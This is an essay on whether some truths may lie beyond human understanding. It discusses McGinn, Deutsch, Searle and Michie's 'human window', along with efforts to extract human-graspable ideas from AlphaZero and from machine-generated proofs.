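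The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the comparison between monkeys and people. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) called McGinn's thesis embarrassing, though he accepted that some things might in principle always be beyond human understanding. He pointed out that a monkey doesn't understand questions about electrons any better than the answers, and wrote, "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People, however, can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and the question baffles them.

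Dennett thought language makes the difference. Chomsky and Fodor had both stressed that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett asked why these should not include the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness.

However, an unlimited number of sentences need not include every possible thought, just as the infinitely many even numbers include no odd ones. People could keep making new sentences forever from the concepts they have and still lack the one they need. Dennett's argument therefore works only if people can also acquire new basic concepts. Fodor denied this, and held that even the concept of a proton is inborn. That would mean Aristotle had the concept but never used it, which is very hard to believe.

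*Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) describes how Uriah Kriegel developed the point about questions further. Kriegel argued that understanding a question involves knowing what would count as an answer. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know the weight, but can see that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Rats have no idea what would count as an answer in trigonometry, so trigonometry raises no questions for them. If people understand the question about consciousness, Kriegel argued, they must be able to understand its possible answers.

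Erhan Demircioğlu replied to both critics in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016), which distinguishes linguistic from non-linguistic closure. The monkey is linguistically closed to electrons because it cannot understand questions about them. But as Bevandić explains, some animals are closed to redness because they are colour-blind, not because they cannot understand questions about it. Humans might be closed to something in this second, non-linguistic way, and their ability to use language would not prevent it.

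This rescues the comparison mainly for closure to what an experience is like. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which things are red by asking his wife. He could also learn the physics of light. The best human parallel is probably McGinn's claim about bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* sets the claim out in steps. To understand a theory, people must grasp all its concepts. A theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would include the concept of those experiences, which people can grasp only by having them. Since people can't have them, they can't understand the theory. Dennett objected that McGinn had assumed this about bats without arguing for it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't apply to prime numbers.

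Demircioğlu (2017) answered Kriegel's argument about questions separately in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*. Bevandić reports one of his examples, in which a person who can only count to ten understands a question about John's weight but not the answer "150 pounds". In many similar cases in mathematics, the question of why a theorem holds is far easier to understand than the answer. A bright twelve-year-old can understand what Fermat's Last Theorem claims without knowing the concepts used in its proof. This example shows that people can understand a question without yet being able to understand its answer. It doesn't establish permanent closure, because the child may learn those concepts later.

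### Having a theory without an intuitive grasp of it

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry say they think the debate has treated two kinds of failure as one. Representational closure means that people could never produce the true theory of something, while psychological closure means that they could never grasp that theory intuitively, even if they had it. People can also grasp a false theory well, as astronomers once did with the theory that the sun goes round the earth.

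Their main example of a true theory that people may be unable to grasp is quantum mechanics. It assigns each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of ½. If only one route is open, the particle arrives a quarter of the time. If both are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring them, and amplitudes can be negative. In one arrangement the sum is ½ + ½, and the particle always arrives. In another it is ½ − ½, and the particle never arrives. One would expect it to arrive half the time in both arrangements, since each route alone gives a quarter.

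The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. But physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, so people can represent the theory in their minds, even if they find it strange.

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of sliding from psychological closure to representational closure. He wants to show that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but much of his evidence describes how confusing people find the subject. In a 1993 book, for example, he wrote that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". The charge fits that book better than his 1989 article, which argues that scientists have no way of arriving at the concept P. But one step in that argument still depends on his readers' failure to imagine anything in the brain that would remove the mystery. A scientist might also have failed to imagine what could explain a particle that has two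 routes open to it and never arrives.

Pavlov (2024) says in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science* that McGinn has not replied, and suggests a reply for him. Physicists can use calculation and experiment to confirm a theory they find bizarre. Philosophers have many conflicting theories of consciousness and no such way to choose between them, so an intuitive grasp may be the only way to tell which is true. This is a reasonable defence for consciousness, at least until somebody devises a decisive experiment. It doesn't apply to a formal proof, because a kernel can confirm the proof is correct whether or not anyone understands it.

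Quantum mechanics may not be a good example of a theory beyond human understanding, either. Boudry and colleagues note that experienced physicists often know what sort of result to expect before they calculate it in detail. They can do this partly because amplitudes behave like waves on water, which also cancel when a crest meets a trough. By Henk de Regt's test, the theory is therefore intelligible to them. They can also explain what would change if someone closed one of the routes. They lack a picture of the particle that makes its behaviour seem natural, but understanding may not require one.

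### Do tools and other people remove the limits?

The comparison with other animals is about what a brain can do unaided, but people seldom work that way. Vlerick quotes McGinn's remark that people walk naturally, swim with effort and shouldn't even attempt to fly, and replies that people fly in aeroplanes. Similarly, a ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that an adult couldn't solve without them.

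Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human brains have hardly changed since then, yet physicists now understand curved space-time well enough to make satellite navigation work. They reached this understanding with the help of instruments, mathematics and many generations of colleagues.

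Tools can also build on one another. Isaac Newton used an imaginary cannonball, fired from a high mountain, to explain how a planet stays in orbit. Once people were used to the idea of orbits, Ernest Rutherford could compare an atom to the solar system. That comparison turned out to be wrong in important ways, but it helped physicists towards a better theory. Boudry and colleagues see no fixed limit to this process. They compare other animals to adding machines, which can do only certain tasks, and humans to computers, which can run any program. The physicist David Deutsch has taken a similar comparison much further.

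They therefore place the burden of proof on their opponents. Anyone who says people will never understand consciousness should show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring them any closer. McGinn would also need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that human minds don't fit it, and his own theory implies that he can't. Kriegel avoids this difficulty by taking the gloomier position that "we have no clue about why we have no clue about consciousness".

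A strong reply from defenders of closure is that every tool has to end by giving some person something they can take in. An ultraviolet detector, for example, turns the light into a number or a visible colour, and the person reading it already has the concepts for those. If a truth involved a concept that no human could form, a tool might be able to express and use that truth, but its output to people would have to leave the concept out, so they would have the answer without understanding it.

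Relying on other people leads to a similar difficulty. Boudry and colleagues say that no single scientist understands everything that went into the 2012 discovery of a particle called the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. As with a long proof that many people share, though, a community understands the whole only if somebody understands how the parts fit together, as somebody surely did for the Higgs boson.

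Vlerick anticipates part of this reply and answers that tools change how people reason, as well as how much they can process. Immanuel Kant thought that the human mind had to conceive of space and time as absolute and independent of each other. Albert Einstein used mathematics and the results of earlier physicists to work out a theory that rejected this idea. This is good evidence that people can outgrow a way of thinking that seems built in, but it doesn't show that they can outgrow every one.

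The burden of proof should depend on how much someone claims. Nobody can survey every tool that people might invent, so nobody could meet Boudry and colleagues' demand even if some ideas were beyond humans. The demand is fair to McGinn, who says that people will *never* explain consciousness. It is unfair to someone who says only that there may be truths people cannot grasp, which Boudry and colleagues accept they can't rule out.

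They expect a limit to feel more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last. If they are right, people could still get further with more time, money or computing power, which would not help if the limit were a wall.

### Could machines have concepts that people lack?

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, thinks machines may come to understand physics in ways that people cannot. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) uses the example of detecting top quarks. These particles fall apart almost at once, so physicists have to recognise them from what is left behind. The traditional method looks for signs of another particle, the W boson, among the remains. A neural network trained on simulated collisions, but given no theory of particles, does significantly better.

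Physicists have tried to find out how such networks work by extracting simple measurable quantities from them. But according to Schwartz, the network always outperforms those quantities alone, and he thinks this extra performance is the key to its power. Physicists value symmetries partly because they make the laws of nature easier for people to understand. A machine might not need them, and might use more powerful concepts that no human could grasp. We don't expect to teach calculus to a cat, he writes, so we shouldn't expect machines to explain everything to us. He therefore rejects the view, held by Mario Krenn and colleagues, that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person.

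The example shows that a network can outperform the explanations people have extracted from it so far, but not that it has a concept people lack. The extra performance might come from thousands of small clues that a physicist could define and measure one by one, but that nobody could keep track of together. The obstacle would then be the length of the explanation, as it may be with the colours in Rule 30's centre column.

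Schwartz also compares the number of adjustable parameters in language models with the number of connections in animal brains. In 2022 he put the largest model he discussed at 540 billion parameters and the human brain at about 100 trillion connections, and predicted that models would overtake people by the end of the decade. We can't tell from these numbers whether a larger system has concepts that a smaller one cannot form. McGinn thought that greater intelligence alone would make no difference to closure.

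An alien concept would be easier to find in a formal proof than in a neural network. The definitions in a Lean proof all lead back to basic terms that people already use, so a person with enough time could state any concept in it, though they might never see what it was for. The numbers inside a neural network come with no such definitions.

### What would count as evidence?

A long record of failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond human minds. McGinn himself calls it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". The cycle double cover conjecture went unproved for about fifty years, although it had a two-page proof. Bewilderment is also weak evidence. People once found it absurd that the earth moves, or that creatures too small to see could kill them, but schoolchildren now learn both.

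Dennett asked McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. AI systems may make it possible to look for one. Suppose a machine writes a short explanation of a result, and machines of a different design read it and can then answer new questions about the result. Capable people study the same explanation for years, with any teachers and tools they like. They can confirm every step, but however the explanation is reworded, they can't adapt the argument or say what would change if the conditions changed.

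Closure would then be a good explanation of why people failed. The machine's explanation is short, so people don't have too much to remember, and it can't simply be badly written, because the other machines learned from it. The result would still not prove that the limit is permanent, since a later generation might find a notation that helped.

Neither McGinn nor Schwartz describes a case like this. The network that recognises top quarks has no short explanation for anyone to study. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not such a case either, because even its compact edition is far from short, and mathematicians are still getting better at explaining it.

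## If people can follow any program, can they understand anything?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks nobody will ever find a short explanation that machines can understand and people cannot. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that has an explanation. Part of his case is that an ordinary computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper.

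### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch asked what capacity our brains might lack. If it is speed or memory, he argued, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is something no machine could supply, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch called "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

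The argument has five premises:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Computation is universal. A machine with a small set of basic operations can carry out any program, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is universal in this sense, so a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program.
4. Brains therefore differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and tools can supply more of both.
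5. People can create new explanations of anything that has an explanation.

Deutsch concludes that no truth with an explanation is closed to people.

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) uses the first four premises to argue that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can. By that term Deutsch means a machine that thinks as people do. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he divides his case into hardware and software halves. The first four premises belong to the hardware half and the fifth to the software half.

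The fifth premise is necessary because somebody has to write a program before anyone can follow it. Nobody gave Einstein a procedure for finding the theory of relativity. Deutsch agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* follows Deutsch in defining a good explanation as one that accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld, but a story about another goddess would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also explains why Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

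### Can a person carry out any program?

The second premise is well established. In 1936 Turing described a single machine that can do the work of any other by reading a description of its rules and following them. The third premise is also true if we ignore limits on time and memory. A person can work through the instructions for any Turing machine without "insight, intuition, or ingenuity", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* puts it. Turing had in mind the human clerks of his day, who calculated by fixed rules.

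But Turing's imaginary machine has an endless tape, and no brain or computer has endless memory. People also run out of time. A machine that does a billion steps a second can finish a computation of 10¹⁵ steps in under twelve days. A person doing one step a second without ever sleeping would need about 32 million years. Working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for fifty years, that person would complete 360 million steps, which the machine does in 0.36 seconds. Eight billion people sharing the job would each need only about 35 hours, but only if no step depended on the result of another.

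Deutsch accepts such limits. He told Patel that some route-planning problems would take anybody longer than the age of the universe to solve, and that he sets aside limits of speed and memory when he says "any" program. If a machine is faster than a brain, he says, people can use it to speed up their own thinking. This answers the objection only if using the machine does speed up their thinking, and it doesn't for somebody who starts the computation and just waits twelve days for the answer.

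Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that a difference in quantity can be so vast that we have to treat it as a difference in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. He also asks what it means to know a prime number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. We can easily describe a larger one as "the first prime after that". It exists, and a computer testing one number after another would eventually find it, but nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson argues that this is because we have an efficient way to write out the digits of the first number but no provably efficient way to do so for the second.

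On this view, much of what we call knowledge consists of having a method that answers questions in a reasonable time. The same seems true of understanding. We would not say that someone understood a theorem if they needed 32 million years to work out the effect of changing its conditions.

Philosophers disagree about how much speed matters to thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* contrasts Daniel Dennett, who thinks speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, with Tim Maudlin, who thinks even an extremely slow system could think. Dennett has in mind creatures that must react to a changing environment in time to survive. A theorem doesn't change while someone works on it, so a slow reader can still understand it, provided they live long enough.

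Aaronson's essay weakens the claim that people can carry out *any* program more than it weakens Deutsch's comparison between people and machines. Machines can't keep up with exponential growth either, and Aaronson stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable seem at least as hard for people as for computers. For tasks that only a machine has time to finish, Deutsch's answer depends on whether people can share the machine's speed.

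### Following a program without understanding it

Rees replied to Deutsch in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay republished on the site Confluence. He agreed that any process is computable in principle, but said that computing something is different from having real insight into it. His example was the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape produced by a very short procedure. The procedure tests a number *c* by starting with 0, then repeatedly squaring the current number and adding *c*. If *c* is −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 belongs to the set. If *c* is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 does not belong. A modest computer can draw the set by testing many complex numbers, but Rees says that nobody can visualise the shape from the procedure alone, the way they can visualise a square or a circle.

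This shows that people can follow a procedure without being able to picture the outcome. But as with quantum mechanics, they can understand a good deal without a picture. For example, mathematicians have proved that the Mandelbrot set is all in one piece, even though some parts look separate in computer drawings.

The philosopher John Searle (1980) had already described a clearer case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can identify the symbols by shape and use the rules to work out which ones to hand back when he receives others. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he hands back are good answers. People outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle has carried out the program correctly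 but doesn't understand a word of the story.

Searle wanted to show that a computer doesn't understand language merely by running the right program. According to the "systems reply", the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even though the man following the rules does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the "virtual mind reply" say that running the program might create a second mind, separate from Searle's. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that if somebody asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer would not give Searle's height.

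The question here is whether the *person* understands Chinese, so we can leave open whether a machine could. According to both the systems reply and the virtual mind reply, he doesn't. A few critics think he might understand without realising it. But if someone asked him in English what the story was about, he couldn't say, so he fails any test that requires him to explain it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich that makes the same point with a crowd. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations with binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

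One of Deutsch's critics in an online discussion used a mathematical example, the Ackermann function. It takes two whole numbers and has three rules:

- *A*(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- *A*(*m*, 0) = *A*(*m* − 1, 1), if *m* is at least 1
- *A*(*m*, *n*) = *A*(*m* − 1, *A*(*m*, *n* − 1)), if both are at least 1

To find *A*(1, 1), for instance, we first need *A*(1, 0), which equals *A*(0, 1), or 2. Then *A*(1, 1) = *A*(0, 2) = 3. Finding *A*(3, 3) this way means applying the rules 2,432 times. A careful person who applied one rule a second would reach the answer, 61, in about 40 minutes without necessarily learning anything else about the function.

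Someone who looks for a pattern can do much better:

| First number | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | *n* + 2 |
| 2 | 2*n* + 3 |
| 3 | 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 |
| 4 | a tower of *n* + 3 twos, minus 3 |

A tower of three twos is 2 to the power 2², or 16, and a tower of four is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. With the formula for the third row, we can calculate *A*(3, 3) in one line, as 2⁶ − 3 = 61.

The critic thought that with unlimited paper and time he could probably compute *A*(5, 5) and still not understand the result. In practice nobody will ever compute it, because it has far too many digits to write down. But people can understand a good deal about it. It is also a tower of twos minus 3, with vastly more twos. Any tower of three or more twos is a power of 16, so it ends in 6, which means that *A*(5, 5) ends in 3. Being able to compute a value is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a lot about it.

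### Why Deutsch can accept the objection

None of this refutes Deutsch, because he doesn't equate following a program with understanding. In his 2019 essay, he says that even our distant ancestors could not have copied complex skills blindly. Someone watching another person cut a groove in wood and fill it with dry kindling had to guess what each action was for. He also says that existing computer programs had no idea what they were doing or why. By Deutsch's account, Searle in his room doesn't understand Chinese because he hasn't found an explanation of what the symbols mean.

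More recently, Deutsch discussed Sam Altman's proposed test, in which a future AI system solves the problem of quantum gravity. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would find it convincing if the system could also explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it.

Accepting the objection, however, leaves the argument almost entirely dependent on the fifth premise. Another of Deutsch's views implies that a capable brain doesn't guarantee understanding. He told Patel that he would guess an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could make the necessary changes to its nerve cells. If that is right, a chimpanzee fails to understand quantum theory mainly because it has the wrong program. People might likewise have brains that could run a program for understanding some truth but have no way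 of acquiring that program.

Deutsch argues that the ability to explain comes all at once. He compares it with ways of writing numbers. A notation that needs a new symbol for each larger unit eventually runs out of symbols, but ten digits are enough to write any whole number if their value depends on their position. He thinks humans made a similar leap and became able to explain everything. But we can't write a half with the ten digits alone without adding a convention, such as a decimal point, so a system can be universal for one purpose and limited for another. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had an exact definition of what a machine can do. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, so nobody can prove that people can produce every explanation.

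Deutsch's reply to Rees doesn't fill this gap. Deutsch treats "people cannot explain this" as meaning "this has no explanation". But Rees can say that an explanation exists and that other beings might grasp it, which involves nothing supernatural. Deutsch's objection holds only if any being that can explain something can grasp every explanation, which is what he was trying to prove.

Deutsch has a better argument. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view, but that anyone who claims there is a limit owes an explanation of it. Mathematicians can give one for undecidable questions, because they have proofs that no algorithm can settle them. Deutsch said that even a law of physics containing a function that nobody could compute might not be beyond our understanding, since we could write the function into the law and study its properties. Mathematicians similarly understand Ω without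 knowing most of its digits. Boudry and colleagues also ask McGinn to explain the limit he claims. This demand is less of a problem for Rees, who in his Confluence essay calls his belief in a limit a hunch.

Patel also asked whether adults with very low literacy could learn quantum computing. He said that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey and couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said they could learn it, unless they had brain damage. He thinks whether they do depends on what they already know and whether they want to learn, and mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. This is plausible for some people. But if every failure to understand something can count as a lack of knowledge or interest, Deutsch's explanation is easy to vary, which makes it a bad one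 by his own standard.

### Does an enlarged mind count as a human one?

Suppose a machine understands something that no person does. If thinking is computation, a person could in principle carry out the machine's program by hand, and Deutsch infers that human brains can think whatever the machine can think. But if the virtual mind reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is right, any understanding would belong to the mind that the program creates, and the person carrying out the program would not gain it, just as Searle does not come to understand Chinese in his room.

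Deutsch's idea of a person supports this. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said that he is nothing but the program running in his brain, and that if it stopped there and ran somewhere else, he would have travelled to that place. By the same reasoning, the machine's program running on a human brain would be the machine's mind in a new location. The brain's owner would still have to learn the explanation in the ordinary way, and their ability to do so is assumed only in the fifth premise.

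Searle would also reject the first premise, because he holds that understanding depends on physical powers of the brain that a program alone doesn't have. If he is right, no program alone can give a computer an understanding that people lack. Rees could still appeal to aliens whose brains have powers that ours don't.

Tools raise a harder question, because people already do much of their thinking with them. Toon (2015), in *Where is the understanding?*, argues that understanding is often spread across the brain, the body and the surrounding world. He draws on research into extended cognition, the idea that tools can be part of a person's thinking. The usual example is Otto, an imaginary man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. Aaronson similarly asks why, if we let a person calculate with pencil and paper, we shouldn't also let them use a computer.

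There may be no sharp line, but it matters what the person does. Someone who works through a long calculation on paper decides what to write and knows what each part is for. Someone else might pass every question about a theorem to a machine and read out its replies. Together, they can explain the theorem and adapt it to new cases. The first person can still describe the plan of the calculation without the paper, but the second can't say anything about the theorem without the machine. Toon's view might allow us to credit the pair with understanding. But if the machine provides all the explanations, saying that people with machines can understand anything amounts to saying that machines can. A case like this is therefore not evidence against Rees's suggestion that some concepts may be beyond human brains even with a computer's help.

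A larger brain is different, because the person might then understand the result themselves. Suppose surgeons gradually increased someone's working memory from four items to forty, and this person could then follow a proof that nobody else can. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that such radical changes would produce a different kind of intelligence, and so would not show that humans are universal. Deutsch could reply that children's minds also grow, and we still say that an adult understands algebra even though they couldn't at the age of three. If the change is gradual and the person keeps their memories and interests, it seems reasonable to say that a human being has understood the proof.

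However, this wouldn't help anyone whose brain had stayed the same. An adult can't explain algebra to a three-year-old, and the person with the enlarged brain might be just as unable to explain the proof to their colleagues. Extra memory might not be enough for that person either. A program written to use four places in memory will keep using four until somebody rewrites it, and a mind might need similar rewriting, which nobody knows how to do.

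### How long, and for whom?

If all five premises hold, people can in principle understand any truth that has an explanation. McGinn would then be wrong to say that people can never explain consciousness, provided it has an explanation. But the explanations could still be long, and people could take a very long time to find them. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, Deutsch says that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", which would be true even if a mystery lasted ten thousand years. He also told Patel that unlimited horizons don't guarantee that we will get anywhere.

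The argument also doesn't specify who will understand a result. It would hold if one specialist managed it after decades of study, or if a person with an enlarged brain did so centuries from now. A number theorist who wants to know why the main estimate in the Riemann proof holds can take Deutsch's argument as a reason to keep trying, but not as evidence that they will find out during their career.

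## Can machine results be turned into ideas people grasp?

People have been trying to get explanations out of machine results since at least 1977, when Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made a table for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The table gave the best move in each of about four million positions, not counting mirror images, but gave no reasons. The side with the queen can force a win from almost every position, and chess masters could normally do so against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto that year, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried many times to beat a program that took its defensive moves from the table, but failed.

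As van Emden and Vellino recall in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie described how the two players then wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but nobody could tell them. Thompson knew how he had computed the table, but it contained nothing like "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board".

The American grandmaster Walter Browne also lost his first bet that he could beat the table within 50 moves. He then studied the ending and won a second bet by capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. People could therefore learn from the table, but they had to come up with the ideas themselves.

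### The human window

Michie compared the table with a program that stores only the rules of chess and works out everything else by search. Anyone can understand such a program and see that its moves must be right, but people can't do its search by hand, because most positions are many moves from the end of the game and the possible continuations soon become too many to track.

A beginner with a printed copy of the table could easily look up the best move in any position, but would know no more about the move's purpose than Searle knows about the Chinese story in his room. The table is also far too large to memorize. Michie thought usable knowledge lies between these extremes, and he used the term "human window" for the range of representations that people can both store and work through.

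Van Emden and Vellino analyse this range as a trade-off between storage and computation. Suppose we plot every program that plays the ending perfectly, with the memory it needs on one axis and the steps it takes on the other. We can ignore any program that needs more of both than some other program. The rest form a curve from small, slow programs to large, fast ones.

There are two ways to move from the ends of this curve towards the middle. A programmer can start from the table, collect all the positions with the same best move, and look for features they share. A rule that tests for those features then replaces the separate entries. A chess expert can start from the search and divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal. Suppose a win takes 12 moves, with ten choices at each. A search of the whole ending considers a trillion sequences, but four searches of three moves each consider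 only 4,000 in total. A player would recognise both the rule and the stages as ideas.

Van Emden and Vellino add that, in an idealised market for computers, programs near the middle of the curve would be the cheapest to run, because saving the last bit of memory makes a program much slower, and saving the last bit of time takes much more memory. They conclude that using concepts saves money. But their argument concerns the price of machines, while the human window depends on what people can remember and work out. They also admit that even the cheapest computer on sale can now hold Thompson's whole table, so replacing it with concepts saves no money. There may also be no program on the curve that suits people, which Michie treated as a separate question for each task.

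Michie thought the question mattered well beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand how the mill behaved under computer control. At first they intervened when the computer was doing better than they could. Later they learned to leave it alone, and then failed to intervene when it was necessary. Michie concluded that a program written only for performance will probably be impossible to supervise.

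### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The strongest chess programs now store their knowledge in the numbers of a neural network rather than in a table or in rules that people wrote. One of these networks belongs to AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017 and which learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

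Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layer the researchers relied on most. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

To find a concept, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the sparsest set of weights that scored the chosen line at least as high as the others at every step. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they looked for weights that gave the chosen line lower scores instead. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, so that they would find concepts AlphaZero had learned late in training.

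Most of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether a concept could be taught to another machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

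The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of positions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 in every thousand concepts survived both filters.

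Four of the world's best grandmasters took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in all |
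|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles at each stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player got only one more right.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square where the grandmaster would have put the bishop immediately. The grandmaster later called the detour clever and explained that the pawn's advance spoiled one of Black's plans and gave White a target. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's moves, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

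Another concept involved playing for space when a pawn behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle at the start but rejected its move in a later one because Black could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had not learned the concept.

The scores are good evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The researchers compared their machine student with one trained on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect unnatural-looking moves. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, so, like Browne, they had to find them in the examples.

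A 2023 study of the board game Go by Minkyu Shin and colleagues covers many more people. It analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. This shows that people can use what machines have found, but it doesn't show how well they can explain it.

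### Rewriting a computer proof for people

Mathematicians had an early chance to rewrite a machine's work in October 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, had written the program. The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all its laws follow from just three. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

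not(not(*x* or *y*) or not(*x* or not *y*)) = *x*.

It is easy to see that this law is true. The left-hand side means that "*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not *y*" both hold. Since *y* and "not *y*" can't both be true, *x* must be. It was hard to determine whether the three laws imply all the others.

Steve Winker had shown that it would be enough to find two elements *c* and *d* for which "not *c*" equals "not(*c* or *d*)". EQP found such a pair after about eight days of computing. Its proof has fewer than 20 lines, but their deeply nested negations are hard to read. Bernd Dahn published a reworked version in 1998, and Louis Kauffman wrote another in a notation where negating an expression means drawing a box around it.

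The proof was always short enough to follow, and better notation made its steps much easier to understand. Winker's result also makes the proof's goal clear. But the expressions for *c* and *d* still seem arbitrary, so a reader who follows every line may not be able to say why such a pair should exist.

### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

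1. **Generation.** A person or machine finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** People or programs confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Someone writes it up so that others can understand it.
4. **Publication.** Referees and other mathematicians accept the result and begin to use it in their own work.
5. **Canonicalization.** Mathematicians find its natural setting and "its right proof rather than its first proof", and it enters the textbooks.

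Machines have sped up generating and verifying proofs far more than the later stages, and Tao expects a backlog that he calls "proof indigestion". An online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. In many cases no expert has offered to vouch for them, and some submitters say they are not qualified to do so.

Tao finds that AI systems write with almost flawless grammar but often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. Claude's padded, unpublished text of the Riemann proof fits this description. He expects such writing to improve, but warns that it can also become too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of the steps they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. This "natural friction" shows readers where to slow down, and a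 proof without it may be "easy to read and hard to learn from".

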